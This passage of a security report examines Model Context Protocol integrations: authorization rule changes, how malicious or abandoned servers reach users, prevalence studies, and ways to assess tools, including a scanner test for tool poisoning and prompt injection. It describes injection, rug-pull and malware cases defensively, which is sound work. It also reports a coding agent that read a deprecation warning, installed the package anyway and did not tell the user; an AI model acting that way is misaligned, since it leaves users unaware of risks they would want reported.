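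*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This count includes servers with fixed tokens, so the gap from the first survey is smaller than it looks. Counted the same way, Zhou and colleagues' figure would be about 70%. The more worrying finding is that 687 tools across a pool of 640 servers appeared to run system commands without requiring a login. The researchers identified these tools by their names and descriptions, so fewer may actually execute a stranger's command.

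A test server can also lead an attacker to real data. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) describes how an attacker got into Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, through its test environment. An MCP server there required no login and had administrator rights over a whole cluster of machines. The attacker later used compromised machine identities to reach parts of the live system and query a database of customers' names and email addresses there.

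### How the authorization rules changed

The designers of the Model Context Protocol have revised its authorization rules repeatedly since the first version. Zhou and colleagues trace the changes up to November 2025, and the protocol's changelog lists those of July 2026.

| Revision | Main change | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required login for remote servers | Nothing |
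| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for logins over HTTP; clients must use a one-time secret called PKCE | A thief redeeming an intercepted code |
| June 2025 | Clients say which server a token is for; servers must check | A token for one server working at another |
| November 2025 | Published client identities preferred over open registration | Attackers registering under a trusted program's name |
| July 2026 | Clients check who issued a code and keep credentials separate for each issuer | Clients giving one service's codes or credentials to another |

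With PKCE, the client generates a secret at the start of a login and sends it only when redeeming the code, so an attacker who steals only the code can't use it. The protection fails if the authorization server doesn't require PKCE. Of Zhou and colleagues' 119 servers, 81 accepted requests that omitted PKCE or used a weak form of it.

The June 2025 rules address token passthrough and malicious servers. Without them, a malicious server could ask a client for a token and use it at someone else's server. WorkOS, which sells login systems, says clients must name the server a token is for in order to prevent this.

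In a November 2025 revision, the protocol's maintainers began to prefer client identities that a program's maker publishes at a web address. The published document lists the program's return addresses, and an attacker can't add one to somebody else's document. But an attacker can publish their own document, so users still have to notice an unfamiliar name on the approval page. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) records that the same revision made it easier for clients to find the right authorization server.

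The July 2026 revision addresses a problem that is unusually common under MCP. A host may be registered with a dozen authorization servers, as the security company Tigera explains, and an attacker who runs one of them can try a "mix-up" attack. The user signs in at a legitimate service, but the client attributes the resulting code to the attacker's server and sends it there. Before redeeming a code, clients must now check that the issuer's name in the response matches the one they recorded.

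According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, clients *must* check the issuer's name if it is present, but authorization servers only *should* include it. If an honest service leaves the name out, this check doesn't protect its users. Another July rule requires clients to state their application type when they register. Its stated purpose is to avoid conflicts over return addresses, so it is partly a compatibility fix.

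The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, the source of the most common flaw in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The deprecation policy that Jaiswal describes allows its removal no earlier than July 2027, and some services will probably depend on it until then. Zhou and colleagues had proposed firmer rules that would require restrictions on return addresses wherever registration remains available.

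These rules don't require a server to have a login. Authorization is optional in the specification, so the 3,233 open servers were not necessarily violating it.

### What the July revision leaves to developers

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, criticizes the July revision for removing sessions, arguing that this moves security work from the protocol to the developers who build on it. A server can no longer check a user once at the start of a session and rely on that afterwards. It has to check every request, confirm that each token was meant for it, and record who owns any long-running task.

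Kale is particularly concerned about handles, the identifiers that now partly replace sessions. A shop's server might return a basket number, which the model includes in later calls. The number appears in the conversation as ordinary text, so an injected instruction could make the model reveal it to an attacker or replace it with another. Kale describes such a handle as a valid credential, which is true only if the server accepts it from anyone who presents it. A stolen number is useless if the server checks that the basket belongs to the person whose token came with the request.

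He also warns about MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers display interactive pages inside the assistant. An attacker who stores a malicious script through one of the server's tools could have it run when another user opens the page, without having to persuade the model. The host displays these pages in a sandbox, which limits the harm.

Kale somewhat overstates how much has changed. The protocol's security guidance already told developers in 2025 to verify every request and not to treat a session as proof of identity. Descope, another company that sells login systems, considers the authorization rules mostly the same as before, with additions that formalise what well-built systems already did. But Kale's practical concern is reasonable, because many systems aren't built that well, and a server that wrongly relied on sessions needs new checks before it can stop using sessions.

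Even the official code has left some security checks to developers. On 20 October 2026, the protocol's maintainers disclosed five flaws in their TypeScript SDK. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) explains that installing the update is not enough to fix three of them. In one, the SDK didn't check whether a token was meant for the server that received it, though the protocol had required this for more than a year. The update adds the check but leaves it off by default. Developers have to make two changes together to turn it on, and a server with only the first will reject every request.

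The most serious of the five could send one customer's data to another without any attack. Clients number their requests from zero, so two clients often use the same number. If a developer had set up a single server object for all clients, the SDK could mix up the two requests and send an answer to the wrong client. The maintainers' example code for four popular web frameworks used this set-up until the fix, and developers who followed it probably copied the flaw. The updated SDK no longer lets clients share a server object, so these developers' servers will stop working properly until they rewrite that part of the code.

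## How do malicious and neglected integrations reach users?

People find integrations in code repositories, registries, package indexes and editors' marketplaces, or a coding agent may choose one for them. The organisations that run these services check different things before a user installs an integration, and some check very little.

Criminals write some harmful integrations as malware. Others start as legitimate software that someone later alters or that its maintainers stop fixing.

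### Copied from a code repository

The most direct route is for a developer to copy a server from GitHub and point an agent at the copy. Scanners that inspect packages in an index don't cover the copy, so any checking is up to the developer.

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two malicious servers that the security firm Apiiro reported in November 2026. They posed as tools for checking a user's points and eligibility on Lighter and Aster, two cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. When an agent started one of them on a Windows machine, the server also started a hidden task. In Apiiro's isolated test, this task fetched an encrypted program about 18 seconds after startup, before the agent had called any tool.

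The malware included a program that steals data and another that watches the clipboard. When the user copies a cryptocurrency address, the second program replaces it with one of the attackers' 23 addresses, so the next payment goes to the attackers. The attack used no injected instructions and no flaw in the agent. Approving tool calls carefully would not have helped, because the malware was already running by the time an approval dialogue could appear.

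The 23 addresses had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices. This total doesn't measure what victims lost, and Apiiro published no count of victims. Some of the money may have come from the same group's other software, since Apiiro linked the servers to an earlier malware campaign.

The attackers brought in users by manipulating GitHub's search. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might make, and one of the group's repositories came first in 18 of them. Developers often judge an unfamiliar project by its popularity and recent activity, and here both were almost entirely fake. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like fakes created in batches. A bot had written 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code.

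### Listed in a registry

A registry is a catalogue of servers, many of which are stored or run elsewhere. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) lists mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP and Smithery among the main ones. A listing usually isn't an endorsement, though users could easily mistake it for one. When OX Security tested 11 MCP marketplaces with a malicious server, nine accepted it without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

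Criminals had used this route by early 2026. An independent developer had written an MCP server for the Oura ring, which records health data. Straiker, which sells security for AI systems, found a version of this server that installed malware to steal credentials. SmartLoader, the operation behind that version, had been spreading such malware since at least early 2024.

Security Affairs' *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware* describes how the attackers first created GitHub accounts that copied the developer's projects and referred to one another, so that each account looked established. They then published the harmful version in a separate repository, without listing the original developer, and submitted it to public registries. A developer who searched a registry for an Oura server could then find the malicious one. Straiker writes that the attack exposed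 thousands of developers, but this does not mean that their machines were infected.

The same malware later turned up on a much larger scale. Island, another security company, found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as agent skills or MCP servers. These fake integrations appeared over 600 times in public registries and catalogues, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. Island's count of more than 14 million downloads covers the whole operation, which mostly did not involve AI integrations.

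A stricter review would catch some of these servers. It would be less effective for remote ones, because a reviewer can read the code in a public repository but can't tell whether the operator's machines run the same code. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article OX Security contributed to The Hacker News, itself makes this point.

### Installed from a package index

Developers publish many local servers on npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages. A host's configuration often starts such a server with `npx`, a command that downloads the package from npm if necessary and runs it.

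Postmark sends email for other companies' apps, and its owner, ActiveCampaign, maintains an official MCP server for it on GitHub. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* explains that someone else copied that code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack, every version up to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the publisher a hidden copy of every outgoing email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025 and lists password reset links and invoices among what it could expose.

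This rug pull changed the server's code but not its tool descriptions. A host that compared the descriptions with the ones the user had approved would have found no difference, and the model would have called the tool as before.

Koi called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use and estimated that thousands upon thousands of emails were stolen. That estimate may be too high. The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 total downloads of the package, including the harmless versions and presumably some automated downloads, and Koi reported the harmful version within two weeks of its release. Koi's co-founder warned that such copying could go unnoticed for months, which is plausible in general but didn't happen here.

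npm deletes packages that turn out to contain malware. Deletion stops new installations, but the package stays on every machine that already has it, and the server carries on copying mail until its user removes it.

The index also lets organisations reserve a prefix, such as `@modelcontextprotocol`, so that only they can publish names beginning with it. But anyone can still publish a similar name without the prefix. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws and malicious packages, records a package from June 2026 named `mcp-server-github` to catch people who wanted the official `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. Its code ran during installation, before anyone had started a server, and sent out details such as the machine's name.

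### Delivered by an editor's marketplace

Coding agents often run inside editors that have marketplaces for extensions. Some extensions add features to the editor without giving the model a tool, so they aren't integrations in this report's sense. But they run code on the same machine as the agent, may be able to reach the same credentials, and often update automatically.

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace distributed a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which adds the company's coding agent to the editor. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that this lasted about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and that Cursor put the number of affected users at 5,000 at most.

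According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the extension's harmful code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, even if the user never opened Claude Code. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine. It then opened a connection to the attacker's server that the attacker could use to log in, and set itself to restart after a reboot. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys, which would show which machines were worth returning to.

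On most machines the last step failed, because logging in requires a remote-access service and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights to turn it on. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH*, the attackers' Windows code also relied on a Unix program that standard Windows machines don't have. But the login key and startup scripts remained even after the extension was uninstalled. Anyone who later turned on remote login would have given the attackers a way in, at least until Cursor and the hosting company took the attackers' server offline.

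Cursor said that Anthropic had not developed the tampered version but, according to TecnoAndroid, did not explain how it came to appear under that name. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft analysed the code, found no malicious version on npm or its own marketplace, and confirmed with Anthropic that nobody had breached Anthropic's systems. The tampering therefore probably happened between Anthropic and Cursor's users.

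The tampered extension may have reached users through Open VSX, a public marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Cursor and other editors built on the open-source code of Microsoft's VS Code rely on Open VSX because Microsoft restricts its own marketplace to its own products. Phorion, the company that discovered the tampered extension, said it found it on Open VSX, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that the marketplace was affected.

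Checking an extension's publisher name, as users are often told to do, "doesn't help when the publisher is real," Sharma told Help Net Security. In this case, users would have seen the right name in the editor maker's own marketplace.

That advice does help against imitations. In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for the Solidity programming language in Cursor. According to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, the fake ranked fourth in Open VSX's search results and the genuine extension eighth, probably because the fake had been updated more recently. After Open VSX removed it, another appeared under a publisher name with a capital I in place of a lowercase L, two letters that look identical in Cursor.

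Open VSX has since started checking uploads before publishing them. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (2026) describes a system that looks for imitated names, exposed passwords and known malicious patterns, and holds suspicious uploads for review. The name check targets cases like the Solidity one. Only the search for malicious patterns might catch a harmful update published under the genuine name.

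Editors can also recommend extensions whose names nobody has registered. Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, some of which did not exist on Open VSX, so anyone could have registered their names there. Koi's researchers registered several and uploaded empty extensions described as placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed them anyway, according to Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*. Google at first closed Koi's report as infeasible to fix, but The Hacker News' *VS Code Forks Recommend Missing Extensions, Creating Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that all three companies have since released fixes.

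### Chosen by the agent

A developer can also ask a coding agent to connect to GitHub and let the agent choose the server. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that researchers at the security company Glow read transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing servers that their maintainers had abandoned. In the GitHub example, the agent chose an old server from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains. The old server's repository carries a notice that it will get no more security updates.

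The researchers looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name. The pattern appeared in several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The study doesn't measure how often agents suggest abandoned servers.

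One explanation, from Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026), is that a model has seen an old tool's name far more often than its replacement's. The old tool may have thousands of tutorials and forum answers, while the replacement has a few months of announcements and documentation. Anthropic's servers were among the first MCP examples, and early tutorials probably used them.

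Abandoned servers can put users at risk without being malicious, because nobody repairs them. Glow's researchers found four serious flaws in Anthropic's old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser. An injected instruction can make the server start any program on the machine instead of the browser, and the user's approval for browsing also covers starting that program. When the researchers reported this, the maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Glow has not seen anyone exploit the flaws.

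The abandoned packages that Glow counted had been downloaded from npm over 17.3 million times since July 2025, and five of them were among npm's 100 most popular MCP packages. Even allowing for automated downloads, the packages are still widely used.

npm has no good way to stop this. An owner can mark a package as deprecated, which adds a warning, but `npx` installs it regardless. In one session the agent looked the package up, read the warning, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. An owner can delete a package only if it has a single owner, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and no other public packages that depend on it. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week. npm itself removes malware, but Glow's researcher found no case in which it had removed a package for being vulnerable.

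Telling agents to search for a current server instead of relying on memory would help them avoid abandoned ones, but it could lead them to fakes. Island's researchers use the term "AgentBaiting" for malicious repositories that an agent finds when it searches for a new skill or server. Relying on memory can also lead an agent to malware. In June 2026, an agent that remembered the old GitHub server's name but left out the prefix could have installed the malicious `mcp-server-github`.

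Companies also accumulate neglected connections of their own. A post on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog compares an organisation's connectors after a year and a half to layers of sediment, and says an agent can't tell which layer it is using. The author, who has run infrastructure for a long time, considers this normal when companies grow faster than they retire old software.

### How common are malicious servers?

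These cases show that malicious servers reach users by several routes, but not what share of all servers is malicious. Three studies from 2026 do not clearly establish that share either. OX Security, which sells security products, carried out two of them. The first covers 15,465 servers listed in five registries. The second covers 542,207 software components that OX analysed between July and October. Infosecurity Magazine summarises its results. In the third study, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 remote servers. Straiker also publishes counts from its own tracking.

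Their percentages refer to very different groups.

| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Address no longer resolves | 2.3% | 5,095 hostnames behind the 15,465 listings |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | MCP servers that OX flagged |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | MCP servers that OX flagged |
| Runs on the publisher's own infrastructure | 67% | MCP servers that OX flagged |
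| Malicious from the first observed version | 82% | MCP servers that OX flagged |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | 7 remote servers that Sohail could scan |
| At least one known vulnerability | 24% | 17,651 servers that Straiker tracks |

OX's first study examined where servers run, not whether they are malicious. It found that 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. A company may well want to know a server's location before sending it data, but a foreign address is not evidence of malice and may be an advantage for a European customer. Another 0.45%, or about 23 hostnames, sent traffic through services that people use to expose a program on a personal computer to the internet.

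The most worrying finding involves only six hostnames, whose expired domains anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server and could reply with any text. No registry check at listing would prevent this, because the server was not yet malicious.

The second study's figures come closest to describing malicious servers, but all its percentages in the table are shares of the servers OX had already flagged as suspicious. Besides MCP servers, the 542,207 components include agent skills and ordinary packages from npm and PyPI, the Python index. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many MCP servers OX examined or how many it flagged, and without both numbers readers can't use the 22% to work out how common prompt injection or tool poisoning is among servers in general. If OX flagged 100 servers in a registry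 of 10,000, the 22% would be 22 servers, or 0.22% of the registry. If it flagged 1,000, the share would be 2.2%. OX also decides what counts as suspicious, and it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

OX concludes that attacks through instructions are more common than malicious code in some ecosystems, comparing the 22% of flagged servers that contained prompt injection or tool poisoning with the 16% that ran code on installation. The comparison is weaker than it looks because remote servers have no code for the user to install. If two-thirds of the flagged servers were remote, the 16% would be about half of the local ones, so malicious code may be the more common problem for users who install servers locally. The difference is clearer for flagged agent skills, where 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and none ran code on installation, as one would expect of written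 instructions.

The 82% figure suggests that postmark-mcp, with its long series of clean versions, was not typical. Most flagged servers were already harmful when OX first saw them, so comparing them with an earlier version would not have exposed them. But OX watched for only a few months, and some of these servers may have had harmless versions earlier.

Sohail's study is much smaller. Of the 179 servers he tried, 76 responded, but 63 of those required a login and six failed to connect properly. An automated scanner examined the remaining seven and rated them all safe. Even if those seven were a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to about 35% of servers being poisoned, at 95% confidence. Sohail says that seven servers can't support a general conclusion.

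Sohail's measurements also date from June 2025, which makes them old by MCP's standards, and he cites the MCPTox benchmark under the wrong authors, which casts some doubt on the study's other details. His main observation still makes sense. A login that protects a server's data from strangers also stops people from scanning its tool descriptions before they connect an account. Smithery required a login for nearly all the servers it hosted, so its users had better protection against unauthorized access but were less able to check for malicious tool descriptions.

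Of the 17,651 servers Straiker tracks, 4,242 have at least one known vulnerability. Attackers could exploit these servers, but that doesn't mean the servers are malicious. Straiker also estimates that about 5% of the agent skills it analysed on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent extensions, were malicious or in a dangerous grey area. Because this is a share of all the skills Straiker analysed, it is closer to a true rate than any of OX's percentages. But it combines two categories, comes from a single marketplace and depends on a security vendor's judgement of what is dangerous.

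Attackers have put at least hundreds of malicious listings into public registries, and most of the marketplaces OX tested would have accepted more. Nobody has published a study that carefully checks a random sample of MCP servers, so any claim that 1% or 20% of all servers are malicious would be a guess. Even a reliable percentage would not give a user's risk, because people don't choose servers at random. A registry could contain thousands of malicious servers that nobody installs, while one tampered update to a popular extension reached up to 5,000 people in a morning.

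## How can an integration be assessed before and after it is connected?

Nobody knows how many servers are malicious, so a user or company has to judge each integration separately. They must find out who publishes it, what code runs and where, what text it gives the model, what permissions it requests, what else the assistant can access, and whether anyone would notice if the integration changed. Three published guides cover parts of this assessment.

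The NSA made nine recommendations in its May 2026 guidance. For the decision to connect, it advises choosing projects that are still maintained, reviewing their code under the organisation's strictest procedure, and keeping tools for public data apart from sensitive records. Most of the other recommendations concern building and running the system, such as checking parameters, confining tools and keeping logs.

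The *MCP Top 10* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software flaws, is still in beta. It briefly describes ten risks but doesn't explain how to check for them. Its definition of tool poisoning is broader than the usual one because it includes compromised tool outputs, so a clean tool description doesn't rule out that risk.

OX Security proposed three questions, according to Infosecurity Magazine: Who controls the tools our agents connect to? Can we verify the code those tools run? Will we know when that code changes?

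| What to establish | NSA | OWASP | OX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes it | Prefer maintained projects | Only indirectly, under supply-chain attacks | First question |
| What code runs, and where | Strict code review; a local server for private data | Tampered dependencies, command injection | Second question |
| What text reaches the model | Filter what tools return | Tool poisoning, prompt injection | No question |
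| What rights it has | Deny every access path the server doesn't need | Exposed tokens, permissions that grow, weak logins | No question |
| What it sits beside | Separate zones for public and sensitive data | Context shared too widely | No question |
| Whether a change would show | Record versions and patches; look for new servers on the network | No separate entry | Third question, for code |

OX's three questions are the easiest to remember, but a server could pass them all and still request far more access than it needs. They also leave out the instructions the server gives the model, which is odd because OX's chief executive named those as part of the problem.

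The NSA warns that a trusted server can change without being approved again, but none of its nine recommendations is to compare a server's current tool descriptions with the approved ones. It does recommend signing MCP messages, which would reveal tampering in transit but not a harmful change made by the server's operator, who could sign the new description too.

### Who publishes it, and what a listing proves

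Often nobody can identify a server's owner. OX found a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A listing in a registry or a product's directory can help, but how much it proves depends on who runs the list.

| | Official MCP registry | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Proves control of a GitHub account or web domain | Verifies a person or business, and the server's domain | Must own or control the services it connects to, with an exception for some plugins |
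| Tool descriptions | No security scan | Automatic scan | Automatic scan |
| Working tools | No test | Review with a test account and the developer's test cases | Test of each tool, for "Verified" listings only |
| After listing | Removes malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers | Daily scan of remote servers | Ongoing reviews, at no stated interval |

The official registry promises the least, and the Model Context Protocol moderation policy tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry checks that a publisher controls the name it publishes under, which makes it harder to pose as a well-known company. According to the Model Context Protocol registry documentation, it leaves scanning server code to others, such as package indexes and the marketplaces that copy its entries. Most of the marketplaces OX tested accepted a malicious server, so a server listed in several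 catalogues may never have had a security review.

OpenAI checks more, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin* as of November 2026. Its "plugins" can contain MCP connections, agent skills or both. The developer verifies an identity and proves control of the server's domain by hosting a code there. OpenAI then scans the server's tools automatically. The developer must fix required set-up and validation errors, but can send other findings to the review team for a decision. For a plugin with an MCP connection, the developer also supplies a test account, a video, five cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline to act.

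Those cases are a good test of whether a plugin does its job, but they are less useful against a dishonest developer, who would choose cases that pass. A tool that misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears could pass all eight.

Anthropic automatically scans each submitted connector and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. If a listing looks highly useful, Anthropic may then select it for "Verified" review, in which people test every tool. As a result, reviewers probably test the most widely installed connectors. But a rarely used connector with access to a company's accounts might need careful review more, and the published criteria don't select connectors based on that access.

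Claude treats the tools the same way under either label, and tools marked as read-only can run without a confirmation for each call. Unless users of a Community connector test a tool themselves, they therefore rely on an automatic scan to have detected whether it was falsely marked as read-only.

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that missing tool annotations accounted for 30% of rejections. This suggests that much of the review work is correcting ordinary omissions, but it doesn't show how many malicious servers the review stops.

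Both companies also restrict who may offer a connector for someone else's service. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors, including ones that just pass requests through. Anthropic requires a server to call its publisher's own services or ones it legitimately passes requests to. If enforced, such a rule would have kept out a copy like postmark-mcp, whose publisher had no connection with Postmark.

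None of this protects someone who bypasses the directory. Claude, for example, also accepts custom connectors, and Anthropic tells developers to use them to test a server before submitting it. Anyone who adds one has to review the server themselves.

### What code runs, and where

A reviewer can read the code of a local server. The NSA advises organisations that already audit software to use their strictest review for MCP servers, especially newer ones, and to offer approved copies through an internal registry. It also recommends checking whether anyone still maintains the project, since many popular servers have been abandoned.

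The reviewer then needs to know that the program on the user's machine came from the code they read. Docker (2025) ties every server it builds for its catalogue to a specific Git commit, a recorded state of the source code, so a buyer can look up and read what went into the release. Someone still has to judge the quality of that code.

A remote server can't be checked this way, even if its publisher puts the source on GitHub. The NSA prefers a local server for private data because less information leaves the organisation. That advice works best for code that somebody has reviewed and confined, since a local program can often read the user's other files.

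Who runs the remote server also matters a lot. A mail company that hosts a server for its own mail service already holds the messages, so using the server exposes little more to that company. If a stranger runs the server instead, they get the messages the assistant reads and probably a token for the mailbox. A clearly identified first-party publisher can therefore partly make up for a buyer's inability to verify remote code.

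### What text it puts before the model

A reviewer should read what the server sends to the model, including the parameter descriptions, and not just the directory summary. Reviewers can also apply Anthropic's rule for developers that a description should say what the tool does and not tell Claude how to behave. OpenAI similarly forbids descriptions that steer the model towards or away from other plugins, and tools that request the whole conversation "just in case".

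Reading takes time, and a company with hundreds of tools will want software to do the first pass. Shaikh and Montaruli tested how well a simple scanner does. It looked for three things:

- instruction patterns, such as a command followed by a tool's name or a web address
- encoded text
- descriptions longer than 500 characters

They ran the scanner on the 45 attack scenarios from their July 2026 experiment and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, including GitHub's. They counted a scenario as caught if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

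| Check | Attack scenarios caught | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Over 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The scanner missed more than half of the scenarios. Some put the instruction outside the description, in places the scanner didn't cover. Others phrased the instruction as a company policy, wrote it in another language or used invisible characters. The check for encoded text caught nothing because the attacks used an encoding it didn't recognise.

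The encoding check and the length limit caught nothing extra in this test. The instruction check alone would have caught the same 20 scenarios, with six false alarms instead of nine. Dropping the encoding check on this evidence would be rash, since an attacker could easily switch to an encoding it does recognise, but there is less reason to keep the length limit.

Six of the nine false alarms came from harmless descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, as in "Use read_text_file instead". Such advice is useful to a model, and a scanner with access to the server's own tool list could allow some of it. The scanner would then need to check for malicious servers that give a tool the same name as another server's.

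The 7.2% is a rough figure. With 125 descriptions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 13%, and the descriptions came from only ten servers, whose authors have their own habits. The 44.4% could also be too high for real attacks, because the scanner is open source and an attacker can rewrite a description until it passes.

### Most alarms are false

Even a fairly low false-alarm rate causes trouble when malicious servers are rare. Suppose a registry has 1,000 servers with one tool each, and assume 1% are malicious. Applying the two rates from the scanner test gives the following results.

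| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.4 | 71.3 | 75.7 |
| Not flagged | 5.6 | 918.7 | 924.3 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about 4 of the 76 flagged servers are malicious, or roughly 6%. A company that rejected every flagged server would turn away 71 harmless ones to keep out four malicious ones, and would still let in five or six others that are malicious. Passing the check lowers a server's chance of being malicious only slightly, from 1% to 0.6%.

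The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of the servers are malicious. If 10% were, about 41% of the alarms would be true. Using the instruction check alone would reduce the alarms in the 1% case from 76 to 52, with the same four true ones among them.

Harmless servers with many tools are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless description has a 7.2% chance of setting off the scanner and the errors are independent, the chance that a ten-tool server triggers at least one alarm is 1 − 0.928¹⁰, or about 53%. The errors are probably not independent, since an author who writes "use this other tool instead" once will tend to do it again, which would concentrate the alarms on fewer servers. A server with only one tool has no second tool to mention, so the table's figure of 71 false alarms is probably an overestimate.

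These numbers support using a scanner to decide what to read first. One person can read 76 short descriptions, and most of the false alarms should be obvious within seconds. Using the scanner to approve everything it doesn't flag would be a mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have better scanners than this one, but their listing rules don't give detection or false-alarm rates.

### What it may do, and what else is connected

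A reviewer can compare the tools that the model can call with the permissions in the access token. They often don't match. For example, a server may offer only a search tool but hold a token that permits deleting the whole account. The model then has no tool for deleting the account, but the server's own code can still do it, and so can anyone who steals the token.

Broad tools make this comparison harder. Anthropic rejects any tool that handles both reading and writing, such as a general `api_request` tool with a parameter for the type of request, so the developer has to split it. OpenAI similarly bars generic tools that can run operations the developer hasn't listed separately for review. These rules let a user accept a connector's read tools and refuse its write tools, and they let an approval dialogue show a specific operation.

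Permissions also tend to grow over time, which OWASP lists as "scope creep". A temporary or vague permission can expand until the agent is able to change repositories or control systems. An integration may therefore have more rights now than when the company approved it, so the reviewer should check the current token's permissions rather than rely on the original request.

The next step is to assess the integration alongside the others in use. As the seven-integration example showed, connectors that are acceptable separately can together form a path for stealing data. Scanners don't help much with this. Shen and colleagues compared existing MCP security tools and found that the ones they reviewed examined single descriptions or single calls and did not model what several tools could do together.

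The NSA suggests sorting tools and models into zones by the sensitivity of their data. A weather tool would go with other public data, and access to health records would need separate controls. Mail is harder to classify because a mailbox contains both private messages and text from strangers, and no zone separates the two. A company can at least decide which other tools share an assistant with the mailbox.

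This part of an assessment goes out of date whenever anyone adds something, so the inventory of integrations needs to show what each one can read, what outside text it brings in and where it can send data. The NSA asks organisations to keep an inventory with versions, patch history and known problems, and to scan their own networks for servers that nobody approved. OWASP calls these "shadow" servers. Developers often set them up with default passwords for an experiment and leave them running.

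### Would anyone notice a change?

Shen and colleagues point out that MCP has no mandatory signing or version pinning for tool definitions. A host can still detect a rug pull in a definition by comparing hashes, then block any tool that has changed and show the user the old and new text.

Shaikh and Montaruli propose hashing a tool's description and input schema. Including the annotations would also be sensible, because otherwise a server could relabel a destructive tool as read-only without changing the hash.

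A hash detects every change, including a corrected spelling mistake. If the host asked users to approve each change, they would soon do so without reading. OpenAI's directory tries to avoid this by scanning published remote servers every day. Changes that pass the automatic checks go live. If the scanner flags a change, it is held and the approved version stays in use. New tools stay unavailable until they are approved. This spares users many approval requests, but a harmful change that the scanner misses goes live without anyone at OpenAI having read it.

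Signed definitions add proof of origin. The publisher signs each tool definition with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. The host can then detect text that another server passes off as the publisher's or that someone has altered in transit. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a 2025 proposal of this kind, ETDI, by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler. It combines OAuth with tool definitions to counter rug pulls and tool squatting, in which a malicious tool takes a trusted tool's name or identity. Signing still relies on the key holder being honest. To stop a rug pull by the publisher, the host also has to record which signed version the user approved and request approval again when it changes.

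According to the official Model Context Protocol registry's FAQ, nobody can edit a version's entry after it is published. Any change needs a new version number. But the entry only describes the server, and the operator of a remote server can still change what the server does.

All of these methods cover only definitions, and a server can turn harmful without changing them, as postmark-mcp did. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, said that OpenAI locked a server's tool list at submission while calls still went to the live server. The reply describes an earlier submission process and its author's role is unclear, but it is consistent with OpenAI's current instructions, which tell developers to keep their live servers compatible with the approved definitions.

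### One release, fifteen sets of dependencies

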